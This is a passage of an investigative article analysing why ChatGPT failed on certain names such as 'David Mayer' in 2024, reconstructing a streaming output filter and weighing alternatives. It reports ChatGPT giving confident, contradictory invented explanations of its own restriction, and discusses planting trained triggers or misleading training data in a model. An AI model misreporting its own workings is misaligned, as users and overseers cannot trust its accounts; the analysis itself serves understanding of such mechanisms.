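Someone else had made the same comparison with another blocked name. In *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Meigo quotes a user who tried four OpenAI models through websites or programs other than ChatGPT and got no error. This user was apparently replying to a four-month-old post about "David Faber", so at least one person had run into the block on Faber's name by about August 2024.

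API requests bypass the ChatGPT application, so if a name works through the API but fails in ChatGPT, the cause is probably something that ChatGPT adds. The names should also have worked in OpenAI's Playground, a web page where developers try out models through the API.

The API test can't rule out two other explanations. ChatGPT may have run a different version of the model from the one Samyn tested, and OpenAI could have trained only ChatGPT's version to avoid the names. The system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that ChatGPT puts before every conversation, could also have included a list of forbidden names. The way the replies failed makes both explanations unlikely.

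The date of a test matters too. Some users reported in early December that ChatGPT wrote "David Mayer" without trouble, but they had probably tried it after OpenAI lifted the block. Samyn's test is more useful because ChatGPT was still failing on the name when Samyn ran it.

### Where the replies broke off

In several tests, including the one Michael Bolton describes on DevelopSense, the reply stopped right after "David". Another user asked what John Mayer's child would be called if the singer named it after the most famous king in the Torah, and the session ended as soon as "David" appeared.

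The best recorded example is the forum user's question about the aliases of the Chechen militant Akhmed Chatayev. ChatGPT gave "Akhmed Shishani" and explained that the second word means "Chechen". It then wrote 'Chatayev adopted the alias "David' before the error appeared.

A filter that compares the latest text with the block list after each new piece would produce this result. The following pseudocode is a reconstruction from what users saw, and OpenAI's actual code may look quite different:

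```
# RECONSTRUCTION from observed behaviour, not OpenAI's code

block_list = ["Brian Hood", "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain", ...]
longest    = number of characters in the longest listed name
recent     = ""

for each piece of text from the model:
    window = recent + piece
    if window contains any name in block_list:
        tell the model to stop
        remove the reply from the screen
        show "I'm unable to produce a response"
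        lock the chat
        exit
    send piece to the user
    recent = last (longest - 1) characters of window
```

The filter needs to keep only the last 16 characters of earlier text to catch any of the six known names when it arrives in pieces. The longest, "Jonathan Zittrain", has 17 characters including the space, and the piece that completes a name must contain at least one of its characters.

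Here is how the filter would handle the end of the Chatayev reply, if the model produced one word at a time:

| New piece | Text the filter checks | Listed name? | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alias | ayev adopted the alias | No | The word appears |
| " | dopted the alias " | No | The quotation mark appears |
| David | pted the alias "David | No | The word appears |
| Mayer | the alias "David Mayer | Yes | The error appears |

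"Mayer" never reaches the screen because the filter checks each piece before sending it.

The model can only add text to the end of a reply. It cannot remove the earlier text from the user's screen or disable the prompt box, so other software must have done both.

The forum user then refreshed the page and saw more of the reply. It now gave the alias in full and continued for about 50 words, including a second "David Mayer" and an account of the theatre historian's trouble with a security list, before breaking off again mid-sentence.

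This was probably the same reply rather than a second attempt, because the wording up to "David" was identical and a new attempt would normally have differed slightly. If it was the same reply, the model had written the name and carried on even though the user saw an error, which is hard to explain if the problem was in the model.

It also suggests that the pseudocode is too simple, because there the model stops as soon as the filter finds a match, while the real model apparently kept going. Perhaps the filter ran alongside the model and the instruction to stop took a moment to arrive. At 70 tokens a second, the model would have written the extra text in about one second. The second break may instead have been an unrelated fault, since another forum user had seen ChatGPT stop mid-sentence on a different topic.

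The refresh doesn't show whether the filter ran on OpenAI's servers or in the user's browser, because either could have hidden text that the servers had already saved. The servers are more likely. Anyone can inspect the code a website sends to their browser, and with so many programmers looking into the problem, someone would probably have found a list of names there and posted it.

### Whether the filter checked the prompt

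404 Media reported that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. That sounds like a filter on the prompt, which would stop a request before the model wrote anything.

An output filter would usually look the same as a filter on the user's prompt, because chatbots tend to repeat the names people give them. The answer to "Who is Jonathan Turley?" normally begins with "Jonathan Turley". Even a name mentioned in passing may appear in the first sentence of the reply.

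To tell a prompt filter from an output filter, a tester can include the name in the prompt but ask for an answer that doesn't need it, such as the number of letters it contains. A prompt filter would stop this request, while an output filter would let the number through. The tester should repeat the request a few times, since the model might write "The name David Mayer has 10 letters" and trigger the output filter anyway.

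The opposite test is to leave the name out of the prompt and ask a question whose answer contains it. An error then points to an output filter. The questions about Chatayev's aliases and John Mayer's imaginary child left the name out, as did the reversed-name prompt that 404 Media reported, and all of them produced errors.

These results show that ChatGPT checked its output, but they don't rule out an additional check on the prompt, which Bolton thought might exist. A conversation reported by NDTV is weak evidence against a prompt check. Ebenezer Don, who says he is a software engineer, had a long exchange with o1-preview, another OpenAI model in ChatGPT, while pretending his name was David Mayer. A prompt filter would have ended the chat as soon as he typed the name, but NDTV doesn't say how he introduced the name.

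The place where the replies stopped is better evidence. A prompt filter that ran before the model would leave no partial reply. A slow prompt filter that ran alongside the model might interrupt a reply, but at an arbitrary point, so it would be unlikely to stop three different replies just before "Mayer".

### Refusals written by the model

OpenAI could have trained the model to decline questions about these people. *Learning to Refuse* (2024), a paper on protecting individuals' privacy in language models, includes dozens of sample refusals for this kind of training. They include apologies, claims not to know the person and statements that the topic is off-limits.

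The samples have a blank where the person's name goes, as in the typical "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide any information about [NAME]". ChatGPT couldn't have shown such a refusal for "David Mayer", because the refusal would have contained the blocked name.

Neither of ChatGPT's two error messages mentioned the name. Their fixed wording doesn't prove that they came from a filter after the model, because OpenAI could have trained the model to refuse with the same sentence every time, but a trained refusal wouldn't have locked the chat.

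OpenAI could change a list of names in the system prompt at any time, without retraining the model. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's instructions into the model itself, uses such a list in its system prompt for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The restricted people include Stephen King, Confucius and Warren Buffett, and the model must answer any question about someone on the list with "I don't have information about that person."

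A list of names in ChatGPT's system prompt is a serious alternative to the filter explanation because it fits two of the main observations. API users write their own system prompts, so the list would not affect them, and ChatGPT's system prompt can prescribe a fixed reply.

A system prompt instruction doesn't fit the other evidence. The *Cortex* list includes descriptions and nicknames, such as "Oracle of Omaha" for Buffett, because the model is supposed to recognise the person. ChatGPT's block depended on the exact name, and users reported that altered forms got through. A model following a system prompt would probably also decline at the start, but ChatGPT began to answer and failed partway through the name. The extra text after the refresh is even harder to explain if the model had been told to stay silent about David Mayer.

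A classifier outside the model could cancel a reply and lock the chat. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for names, but one that detects personal information would be a closer match. OpenAI has since built such a classifier, called Privacy Filter. According to the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), the filter can miss uncommon names and initials and can wrongly remove the names of public entities when the context is ambiguous.

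Privacy Filter may be unrelated to the 2024 block, but its mistakes show what to expect from a classifier that judges names in context. Such a classifier should sometimes miss "Guido Scorza" and sometimes stop a harmless "David Meyer". In the reported tests, ChatGPT stopped "Guido Scorza" and let "David Meyer" through. A classifier could learn to do this if OpenAI trained it on six exact names, but OpenAI would have little reason to use a classifier for that.

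### Glitch tokens and trained triggers

The best-known glitch token is "SolidGoldMagikarp". A model asked to repeat a glitch token can respond with an unrelated word or an evasive answer, which is why one forum user thought of glitch tokens when ChatGPT failed to say "David Mayer".

But the name is common and normally spans several tokens, and heise online found that ChatGPT could write "David" and "Mayer" separately. The theory would also require six such accidents, at least three of them with the names of people who had complained about ChatGPT or publicly discussed deleting their data.

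ChatGPT's token vocabulary had changed since the discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp", so new glitch tokens were possible. But they would also affect the same model through the API.

heise online raised a broader possibility, that the model had learned to avoid the name. This might have happened by accident, or someone might have planted misleading text in the training data. A commenter elsewhere suggested that the model had picked up the pattern from articles about people who wanted to be forgotten.

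OpenAI could also have done it deliberately, by collecting thousands of conversations that mention the name, pairing each with the same error text, and training the model on the pairs. That would change the model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate the next token, until the name reliably triggered the error text.

A trigger in the weights would differ from a filter in several ways:

| Test | Trigger in the weights | Filter on exact names | What users saw |
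| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for the name through the API | Also fails, if the weights are the same | Works | Works |
| Use a similar name or describe the person | Might also fail | Works | "David Meyer" and "David de Rothschild" worked |
| Try the same prompt again | Might occasionally work | Fails whenever the reply contains the name | Usually failed |
| Unblock one name | Needs more training or an older model | Needs one deletion from a list | "David Mayer" worked again within about a week, while the other five still failed |

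The second row depends on how well the training worked. Training on one name changes weights that the model also uses for related text, so the refusal might spread to similar names or to descriptions such as "the theatre historian from Manchester". Careful training could limit this by including similar names with normal answers. The refusal didn't spread, and the test is informative mainly when it does.

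One comment in Meigo's thread complicates the third row. A participant wrote that ChatGPT sometimes did respond, which might suggest that the trigger didn't always work. But the comment doesn't include the prompt or the date, so the reply may not have contained the exact name, or OpenAI may already have lifted the block.

Don also tested o1-preview and reported that it had trouble writing the name too, which is a little more evidence that the refusals didn't come from training. If they did, OpenAI would have had to train the trigger into at least two models and keep it out of the versions that developers used, whereas one filter could cover both models in ChatGPT.

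The tests can't exclude every combination of training and filtering. OpenAI could have trained the model to send a hidden signal when it was about to write a listed name, and programmed ChatGPT to show an error in response. This would still require software outside the model to cancel the reply, and it would be more complicated than checking the reply against a list of names.

### A regular expression that nobody saw

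Several accounts also describe how the filter matched the names. Sewell (2024) gives the most specific account in *Solved*, a post on the website of the software company Builder.io. He writes that ChatGPT's internal code uses regular expressions, or "regexes", to look for particular names and throws an error when it finds one.

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. A pattern for dates, for instance, might match any two digits followed by a slash and two more digits. A pattern that matches only "Brian Hood" does the same job as an ordinary text search for that name.

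Sewell gives no source for his claim about ChatGPT's code. His post has a picture of a regular expression with Hood's name and the label "maximum security", but he doesn't say that it came from OpenAI. The real matching code he describes is from Builder.io's own product, which also disables content that matches a list of patterns. This makes it plausible that a software company would solve the problem this way.

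His better evidence is the filter's behaviour, which he reports was so strict that small changes to a name got past it. But a plain text search would be just as strict. Regular expressions are useful mainly because one pattern can cover many variations, so if OpenAI used them, it apparently didn't use them for that.

Outsiders probably can't tell from ChatGPT's replies how the filter matches names, because a regular expression, a text search and a lookup table could all produce the same errors if given the same names. Sewell is also unreliable on why the names were there. He writes that the people on the list had tried to sue OpenAI, but at least Turley and Zittrain had not.

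The other descriptions of the filter are also inferences. Forum users and Zoeller reasoned from ChatGPT's behaviour, and so did Techdirt when it wrote that OpenAI had hard-coded the names. None of them published code or an internal document from OpenAI.

OpenAI told The New York Times that a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection. This supports part of the inference because it is consistent with a filter outside the model, but "flagged" could refer either to the check that stopped the replies or to an earlier step that put the name on a list. The statement doesn't describe how the matching worked.

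### ChatGPT's explanations of itself

Users also asked ChatGPT what was wrong, and its answers contradicted one another. Before OpenAI lifted the block, some users got the reply that names were generally unrestricted. According to NDTV, another user asked about a disguised version of "David Mayer" and got the reply that the name "closely matches a sensitive or flagged entity" and that safeguards existed to prevent misuse and protect privacy.

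The answers were no more consistent afterwards. Cuthbertson received the list of possible causes along with an assurance that OpenAI's updates were improving the model's "comprehension". The New York Times asked a similar question and got "I'm not sure what happened there!", followed by a claim that ChatGPT could normally mention any name unless it was related to something harmful or private.

The model answers using only the current conversation, the system prompt, any web pages ChatGPT has looked up and what it learned in training. A filter in the serving layer appears in none of these unless OpenAI describes it there. After an error, the user had to open a new chat, so the model didn't have the failed reply either.

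However, a user who asks "Why can't you say David Mayer?" has already told the model that there is a restriction. The model can then produce a likely reason, because chatbots commonly withhold things for reasons of privacy, copyright or content policy. The answer about a "flagged entity" happens to resemble OpenAI's later explanation, but this doesn't show that the model knew about the filter.

ChatGPT's statements about its training data were not much more useful. When The New York Times asked about the confusion between the historian and the Chechen militant, ChatGPT replied that it had no direct information. Yet its reply about Chatayev a few days earlier had described the same confusion. One copy of that earlier reply cites Wikipedia, so ChatGPT may have found the story on the web rather than in its training data.

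Don went furthest in trying to get an explanation out of ChatGPT. He thought a hidden footnote was stopping o1-preview from writing the name, so he asked for a film script based on their conversation, hoping it would include the footnote's contents. The script did include something, and Don then asked what private data ChatGPT had about David Mayer. But a model asked to write a script with a secret footnote can invent the footnote.

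A better check would be to ask ChatGPT why it can't write a name it has never had trouble with. If it gives an equally confident explanation about privacy and flagged entities, its explanation for "David Mayer" is very weak evidence of the real cause.

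## What OpenAI said in December 2024, and why each name may have been listed

OpenAI's explanation is better evidence than its chatbot's guesses, but it is very short. On Monday 2 December, SiliconANGLE's *Who is David Mayer?* (2024) noted that the company had not commented publicly. OpenAI also did not answer questions from Cuthbertson and Ars Technica.

OpenAI made its first statement on Tuesday 3 December. It told TechCrunch, which Mind Matters quotes, that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold "certain information about people to protect their privacy". OpenAI would not give TechCrunch more detail about its tools or process.

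OpenAI told The Guardian, also on Tuesday, that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses", and that it was working on a fix. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI first gave the sentence about privacy and later added the admission of a mistake.

Later that week Metin Parlak, an OpenAI spokesman, told The New York Times that the company did not comment on individual cases, and repeated the sentence about privacy. The company declined to discuss the circumstances around "David Mayer", but said that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection and that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Deccan Herald reprinted the Times article on 7 December.

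### What the statements confirm

OpenAI has at least one tool that can flag a name and keep it out of ChatGPT's replies, and the tool blocked "David Mayer" by mistake. The only evidence that this was a mistake is OpenAI's own statement, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing error.

The tool's purpose is slightly uncertain. The words The Guardian quoted do not mention privacy. TechCrunch and The New York Times both linked the tool to privacy when paraphrasing OpenAI. The link is probably right, since two outlets reported it and OpenAI was discussing privacy in general on the same day. Ars Technica, not OpenAI, used the term "block list", in summarising the statement to The Guardian.

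OpenAI didn't say whether the same tool had flagged the other five names. It also didn't say how many more names there were, whether an employee had to approve each one, or what counted as a reason to flag a name.

OpenAI could truthfully have used "mistakenly" to describe several different errors. The tool might have flagged the name even though nobody had made a request. A man named David Mayer might have sent a valid deletion request, and OpenAI might have blocked everyone with that name when it meant to withhold information only about him. Or an employee might have approved an entry that should have been narrower.

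OpenAI never said that the issue had nothing to do with the GDPR or personal requests, although Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"* reported that it had. When the Guardian asked whether the Mayer error was related to a right-to-be-forgotten procedure, the company declined to comment.

OpenAI unblocked one name and left five blocked during a week when reporters were asking about all of them. If the other five blocks had also been accidents, OpenAI could easily have removed them. A Mashable article, reposted in Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT now responds to searches for David Mayer* (2024), took this as a sign that the remaining blocks had a legal reason. It is stronger evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep them, or at least hadn't finished reviewing them, than that the reason was legal.

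### The evidence for each name

The public evidence about the six people is very uneven:

| Name | Known complaint | Known deletion request | The person's own account | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue for defamation in 2023 | None | Says OpenAI accepted no responsibility and that he never went to court | Strong for the complaint as the cause, because the error appeared within months |
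| Jonathan Turley | Wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had defamed him | None | Says he did not sue, OpenAI never contacted him and he doesn't know the reason | Moderate for the complaint, because he made no known demand and the date of the block is uncertain |
| Guido Scorza | None about false statements | Probably one, in 2023 | Posted about using the right to erasure against ChatGPT | Moderate for the request, because neither the request nor a reply is public |
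| Jonathan Zittrain | None | None | Says he made no request and doesn't know the reason | Very weak for every explanation |
| David Faber | None | None | None in the coverage | None, and even his identity is a guess |
| David Mayer | None | None | David Mayer de Rothschild denies a request; the historian of that name died in 2023 | Strong for a mistake, but nothing shows which David Mayer it involved, if any |

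Scorza more likely than not filed a request. Techdirt and SiliconANGLE describe his post as advice on how to make such a request, while ZME Science writes that he posted about having filed one. The Wall Street Journal reports that he regularly tests data protection rules on himself, so he may well have filed one.

In a December 2024 column, Turley wrote that people who looked up his name in ChatGPT had been getting an error "for more than a year". If so, OpenAI blocked his name before mid-December 2023, within about eight months of his complaint. But he doesn't say how he knows, and the column is wrong about Mayer. It says ChatGPT still would not name him, although OpenAI had lifted that block about two weeks earlier.

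Turley also thinks what these people have in common is that ChatGPT had told false stories about all of them. Such stories are documented about Hood and Turley himself, but none is known about Zittrain or Faber. The historian David Mayer's troubles came from a terrorist watch list, years before ChatGPT existed.

Zittrain's name is the hardest to explain, because he wrote on X that he had made no request. TechCrunch had noted that he speaks a lot about the right to be forgotten, and wrote that everyone on the list could conceivably have made a formal request. His interest in the right doesn't make him likely to use it, though. He has called it a "bad solution to a real problem", because the incentives favour removal.

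Zittrain had also just published an article about controlling AI agents, drawn from a forthcoming book, and Techdirt wondered whether it had triggered the block. SiliconANGLE went further and considered malice or excessive caution by OpenAI more likely because Zittrain had warned about the dangers of AI and Scorza worked for a regulator. No evidence supports this. Many people criticise OpenAI more loudly than Zittrain does, and the coverage doesn't report a block on any of them. Turley, who had publicly criticised Bill Gates and knew of Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI, wrote that he did not believe his block was retaliation.

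The only explanation for Faber is Techdirt's guess that he might have made a deletion request. Most reports assume he is the CNBC anchor, apparently because that is the best-known person with the name. Users linked "David Mayer" to a Rothschild by the same reasoning.

### David Mayer of Manchester

One David Mayer was a theatre historian, born in Chicago in 1928. He served in the US Army and became a professor of drama at the University of Manchester, where he wrote about pantomime and early film.

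His trouble began with Akhmed Chatayev, a Chechen militant 51 years younger who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Akhmed Chatayev*, the United Nations and the United States put him on their sanctions lists in October 2015, and American officials later suspected him of planning the June 2016 bombing of Istanbul's airport.

The website of Lursoft, a Latvian data company, has a copy of a British sanctions entry that lists "David Mayer" as a "good quality" alias for Chatayev. "Odnorukiy", Russian for "one-armed", is listed as a lower-quality alias. The entry gives Chatayev's date of birth as 4 July 1980.

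In 2016 the historian discovered that the shared name had put him on an American security list. He could not travel to the United States or receive post from there. His family told The New York Times that the confusion also froze financial transactions and blocked important academic correspondence. Newspapers reported the story in December 2018, when he had just turned 90. He was still dealing with the problem in November 2020, and according to The New York Times it frustrated him until his death in August 2023, at 94.

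The two men's dates of birth would have distinguished them, but the system that stopped the historian's post apparently checked only the name, as ChatGPT's filter also seems to have done. This similarity helps explain why so many people thought of him in December 2024. His daughter Catherine told The New York Times that he "would've almost enjoyed" the episode, because it would have vindicated the effort he had put into his case.

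However, no source links him to the block. OpenAI would not tell the newspaper whether his troubles were related to it, and neither the newspaper nor his daughter is known to have mentioned a request to OpenAI.

The timing also makes a request from him unlikely. Binns and Edwards (2024) point out in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that data protection law gives rights to living people. ChatGPT came out less than nine months before the historian died, so he would have had to make the request in that time, in his mid-nineties. OpenAI could have granted a later request from his family as a courtesy, but there is no sign that they made one.

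The other possible link is a tool that copied names from sanctions lists. That would explain "mistakenly flagged", since the tool would have treated an innocent man's name as a terrorist's. But such a tool should also have copied Chatayev's real name, which ChatGPT wrote while "David Mayer" was still blocked.

He is also only one of many candidates. Once the name worked again, ChatGPT's web search returned an American politician, David R. Mayer, along with de Rothschild and the historian. Private individuals called David Mayer would not appear in such a list, but they too could have sent OpenAI a form. Reuben Binns, a computing professor at Oxford and co-author of the paper on reputation, told The Wall Street Journal that "there's lots of David Mayers out there".

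### Threats, requests and mistakes

Most of the serious explanations involve a legal threat, a deletion request or a tool error. Each explains at least one name well but others poorly.

Legal threats explain why Hood's name was blocked. They may also explain Turley's, if a law professor's public accusation of defamation counts as a threat. A reader commented under Turley's column that his name alone conveyed a real threat of litigation. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and ethics at Oxford, told The New York Times that she could imagine legal trouble over hallucinations being a consideration behind some of the blocks.

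The explanation fits Scorza less well. He had not threatened to sue, but OpenAI had good reason to take a complaint from an Italian regulator seriously. No legal threats are known to have come from Zittrain, Faber or any David Mayer. The case of Mark Walters also counts against the explanation, because ChatGPT would write his name even though he was suing OpenAI.

Deletion requests explain the block on Scorza's name. They could also explain the blocks on Faber, about whom almost nothing is known, and on Mayer, if OpenAI handled somebody's request too broadly. The Wall Street Journal reports that under OpenAI's policy anyone can ask the company to remove or limit access to data about them, wherever they live, so the fact that several of the people are American doesn't count strongly against this explanation. Hood and Turley could have sent requests too, although their complaints are enough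 to explain the blocks. Zittrain says he didn't send one.

The larger problem, which ZME Science raised, is that if every deletion request led to a block, there should have been far more than six blocked names. The objection is stronger because many requests would come from private individuals, some of them with common names. ChatGPT would then fail whenever it wrote a class list or a wedding invitation that included one of those names, and users would probably have complained in large numbers.

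It is hard to believe that complaints about hundreds of common names could have gone unnoticed, although the early report about "David Faber" did.

The names that users found also fit poorly with the idea that the list came mainly from successful deletion requests. OpenAI says it weighs each request against the public's interest in access to information. A private person should usually do better in that comparison than a mayor, a television anchor or a member of a regulator's board, so a list built mainly from successful requests should consist mostly of people unknown to the public. The names users found would then be untypical of the list, which is possible because users could test only the names they thought of.

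A simpler possibility is that OpenAI handled most requests another way, or refused them, and blocked names only for the few people it most wanted to satisfy. Scorza would be an obvious choice. If so, his name was blocked because of who he was, not just because he asked.

OpenAI said that "David Mayer" was flagged by mistake. Celia Lam, a media scholar at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, told The Wall Street Journal that she saw no intention behind the episode. Zittrain and Faber may have been flagged by mistake too. For example, a tool that looked for people connected with deletion requests might pick up Zittrain because his name often appears near the phrase "right to be forgotten".

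The idea that names were listed by mistake is guesswork, and a little too convenient, because a mistake could explain any name. It needs independent support, which only Mayer's case has. OpenAI left five names blocked, which counts against it. Zittrain had said publicly that he didn't ask for his block and didn't understand it, so OpenAI could easily have called that a mistake too. Hood's block was almost certainly not a mistake, because it followed a formal legal letter.

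The list therefore probably has more than one origin. OpenAI may have added Hood by hand in 2023 and later connected the same filter to a tool for processing privacy requests, and that tool may then have flagged Mayer by mistake. This would fit everything OpenAI has said, but it would not explain why Zittrain and Faber were listed, and no one outside the company has shown that it happened.

### Did Ars Technica know why?

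The headline of Benj Edwards's article in Ars Technica ended "and we know why". Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, saw it while finishing his own article and wrote that Edwards "falsely claims" to know why OpenAI had blocked the names. Masnick thought Edwards had little more than the same speculation as everyone else.

Edwards replied in the comments that nothing in his reporting was false. He wrote that certain names stopped ChatGPT because OpenAI had added them to a hard-coded filter meant to prevent false statements about people.

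Edwards and Masnick were partly answering different questions. Edwards was explaining why ChatGPT stops when it reaches "Jonathan Zittrain". The cause is almost certainly a filter that contains his name, and Edwards was justified in saying he knew that. Masnick was asking why OpenAI put Zittrain's name in the filter, which Edwards didn't know.

His article is more careful than its headline. It says that Ars Technica knows when the filter originated, and that "as a result" the other names are "likely" there because of complaints about confabulation. This inference from one case to the rest works well for Turley but not for Zittrain, who has no known complaint. The article also states the filter's starting date with more certainty at first than it does later.

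That date depends on a settlement with Hood that other accounts don't mention. Hood never filed his suit, but Binns and the law professor Lilian Edwards write that it was "apparently dropped in February 2024", ten months after the supposed settlement. SiliconANGLE reports that he withdrew his legal action after GPT-4 stopped producing the false claims. An agreement in April 2023 could still have led to the filter, but it is too uncertain to use as an explanation for five other names.

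Another weakness in Edwards's claim about the filter's purpose is that OpenAI spoke in December 2024 of protecting people's privacy and did not mention false statements. Protecting privacy and preventing false statements overlap, since a false accusation of a crime is also inaccurate personal data, but Scorza may have asked OpenAI to delete accurate data.

Masnick was right about the main point, though his article has the same fault. According to its headline, OpenAI hard-coded the blocks "to avoid nuisance threats", and he later describes the policy as removing the "loud threatening complainers". His account of the six names supports this explanation for Hood and perhaps Turley. He says that Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor demanded a block, and that nobody knew about Faber.

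### Whether OpenAI's refusal to deny was an answer

OpenAI confirmed to The Guardian that it had a tool for flagging and hiding names, but it neither confirmed nor denied that the error was related to a right-to-be-forgotten procedure. A commenter on the LessWrong forum took these two responses together as unintended, indirect confirmation that the error was related to such a procedure.

The argument needs a third premise, that OpenAI would have denied the connection if it could. OpenAI faced rumours about censorship and a banking family and would have gained something by saying that nobody had asked for the block, so if it didn't say this, perhaps it couldn't.

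The commenter connected this with "Glomarizing", the practice of refusing to confirm or deny. The word comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a Soviet submarine. The agency would neither confirm nor deny having records about the ship. Such a refusal protects a secret only if the speaker also uses it when there is no secret. If the speaker says "no" whenever the answer is no, listeners can infer that "no comment" means yes.

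In an earlier case at OpenAI, people connected with the company had refused to say whether they had signed non-disclosure agreements that forbade them from disclosing this. The commenter had correctly taken their silence as evidence of the agreements.

The main objection is that OpenAI told The New York Times it doesn't comment on individual cases. A company with this policy will decline to answer whether or not a request exists, so its silence isn't evidence either way.

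How strongly OpenAI's silence suggests a deletion request depends on how often the company would have issued a denial if there had been no request. As an invented example, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a deletion request caused the Mayer block, and that OpenAI would certainly decline to comment if one had. If OpenAI would also always decline when there was no request, the chance stays at 30%. If it would decline half the time, the chance rises to about 46%. For the chance to reach 95%, which might reasonably be called confirmation, OpenAI would have to issue a denial in about 98% of the cases without a request.

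The commenter can reply that OpenAI broke its own rule against commenting on individual cases when it said that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Since OpenAI answered one question about the name, its choice not to answer the next might be significant.

OpenAI could say that a tool had made an error over a name without disclosing anything about a particular person, but saying whether a David Mayer had asked for deletion could reveal what a private individual had done, especially once the press was looking for him. If OpenAI said that there had been no request in the Mayer case, reporters would ask about Scorza next, and a "no comment" there would look like a yes. The press office may also not have known the answer that day.

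The comparison with the non-disclosure agreements is weaker for a similar reason. A former employee who had signed nothing could say so without losing anything, so that person's silence was informative. OpenAI, however, has to consider everyone who has sent or will send it a deletion request.

OpenAI's use of the word "privacy" is probably better evidence for the commenter's conclusion than its silence. The word makes a procedure for personal data more likely than one for defamation claims, though a press office might choose "privacy" simply because it sounds better than "lawsuits". The Guardian asked about David Mayer, and even if a deletion request led to that block, it would not explain the other five.

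## Harm to users and openings for misuse

The block affected every David Mayer, whichever one OpenAI had in mind, if any. Michael Bolton, the software tester behind DevelopSense, estimated that there are about 1,000 David Mayers in the United States, based on how common the first name and surname are. He warned that his sources were "not terribly reliable" and possibly out of date.

Bolton's estimate of 1,000 David Mayers is about three in a million in a population of 335 million. He thought the true figure was probably somewhat higher, because his method ignores how first names vary with ethnicity. Ars Technica guessed that there were "hundreds if not thousands". Both figures are estimates, but if OpenAI meant to protect one David Mayer, it probably also blocked the name of hundreds of others.

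"Brian Hood" and "David Faber" are also combinations of ordinary names, and OpenAI kept both blocked when it unblocked "David Mayer". "Guido Scorza" and "Jonathan Zittrain" are much rarer, so those blocks probably affected few people besides the two men.

Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer. The filter stops the whole reply, so the teacher loses the other pupils' names too. Bolton imagined a David Mayer who wants help with his résumé, which would normally have his name at the top. Both could use an initial or a placeholder instead, but only if they realised the name was the problem, and the error message didn't identify it.

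Bolton also imagined a climate expert called David Mayer whose work ChatGPT could never cite. A real David Mayer, in another field, is a professor at the University of Michigan's business school with more than 50 articles and book chapters, according to his profile on the PSI Network website. The block would have affected his citations less than Bolton feared, because reference lists often give only initials for first names, and "Mayer, D." doesn't match the blocked name. But a question about who studies leadership and ethics could have failed, since the answer might give his full name.

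Reuben Binns, an Oxford computing professor, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs a way to distinguish people who share a name. People usually do this by adding a job, a town or a date of birth. A filter that only compares letters cannot use such details. To use them, it would have to identify which person a sentence is about, and it would sometimes get this wrong.

OpenAI warns in the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that a filter that uses context to identify names can also miss uncommon ones. Such a filter might therefore be better for the many people named David Mayer but worse at protecting people with rarer names.

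### The people on the list

Jonathan Turley told The New York Times that it was "chilling" for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased" after someone raised the error. In his December 2024 column, Turley asked whether people should have "a positive right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten. He acknowledged that such a right had no established precedent in the United States. He thought only legislation was likely to solve the problem, because executives have little reason to restore a missing name if they face no consequences for leaving it out.

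OpenAI replaced a false statement about Turley with no statement at all, and by his account it never asked him whether he wanted that. His complaint doesn't depend on the word "erased", which is too strong, since he noted that other websites and systems still showed his name.

Jonathan Zittrain found that the block could also distort answers about other subjects. He described this in an essay published in The Atlantic on 17 December 2024 and included in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). When he asked ChatGPT who had founded the center, it named two of his colleagues but not him. When he pressed it for more, it started again and then stopped with the error. Someone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to think a founder was missing.

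Ted Rall, an American political cartoonist, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023 that ChatGPT had libelled him. He wrote in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that by April 2025 his own name produced the error, and that one of his readers had reported the same result. When he asked who had written one of his books or won one of his prizes, ChatGPT either refused or gave a false answer.

A name block can make false answers like these more prominent. Suppose ChatGPT would name the right author in eight replies out of ten and someone else in the other two. The filter stops the eight correct replies and lets the two wrong ones through, so a user who keeps regenerating the reply will eventually get a wrong answer.

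Rall believes OpenAI keeps an "enemies list". He says the company did not answer his emails, so his evidence is mainly that the error followed his complaint. He worried about the error's effect on his career, but his only support was a reply from Grok, another chatbot. He expected ChatGPT to have about one percent of the search market that year.

The blocks also drew attention to the people on the list. The Wall Street Journal noted that David Mayer was not a well-known name until ChatGPT refused to write it. Reporters had to repeat the accusations against Hood and Turley to explain why OpenAI might have blocked their names, though they also said the accusations were false.

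A Mashable article reposted by the DPEX Network compared the block on "David Mayer" to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes it better known. After OpenAI lifted the block, ChatGPT searched the web for the name and began its answer by saying that ChatGPT had trouble with it.

### Zittrain's argument for disclosure

Zittrain had told reporters that he didn't know why ChatGPT blocked his name. He asked OpenAI while writing his essay, and the company said that ChatGPT blocked only a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or to avoid persistent hallucinations. Around 2023, someone at OpenAI had apparently spot-checked the names of a few professors, found false statements about Zittrain, and added him to the list.

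The essay gives OpenAI's reason for blocking Zittrain's name, although Rall writes that Zittrain has no idea why ChatGPT stops at it. That reason is the best evidence for why the name was on the list, and it is more than OpenAI had said publicly about any of the five names it left blocked. It also counts against Rall's theory, because Zittrain had not complained about anything.

The explanation is still second-hand, and nobody has published the false statements that the spot-checker saw. Zittrain disclosed that OpenAI supports a data project at the Harvard Law School Library, which he directs, and that The Atlantic has a corporate partnership with OpenAI.

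His larger argument starts from an apparent conflict. Chatbots are unpredictable, since a small change to a prompt can produce a very different answer, yet their makers shape those answers through training, hidden instructions and filters. The name block is unusual mainly because users can see it.

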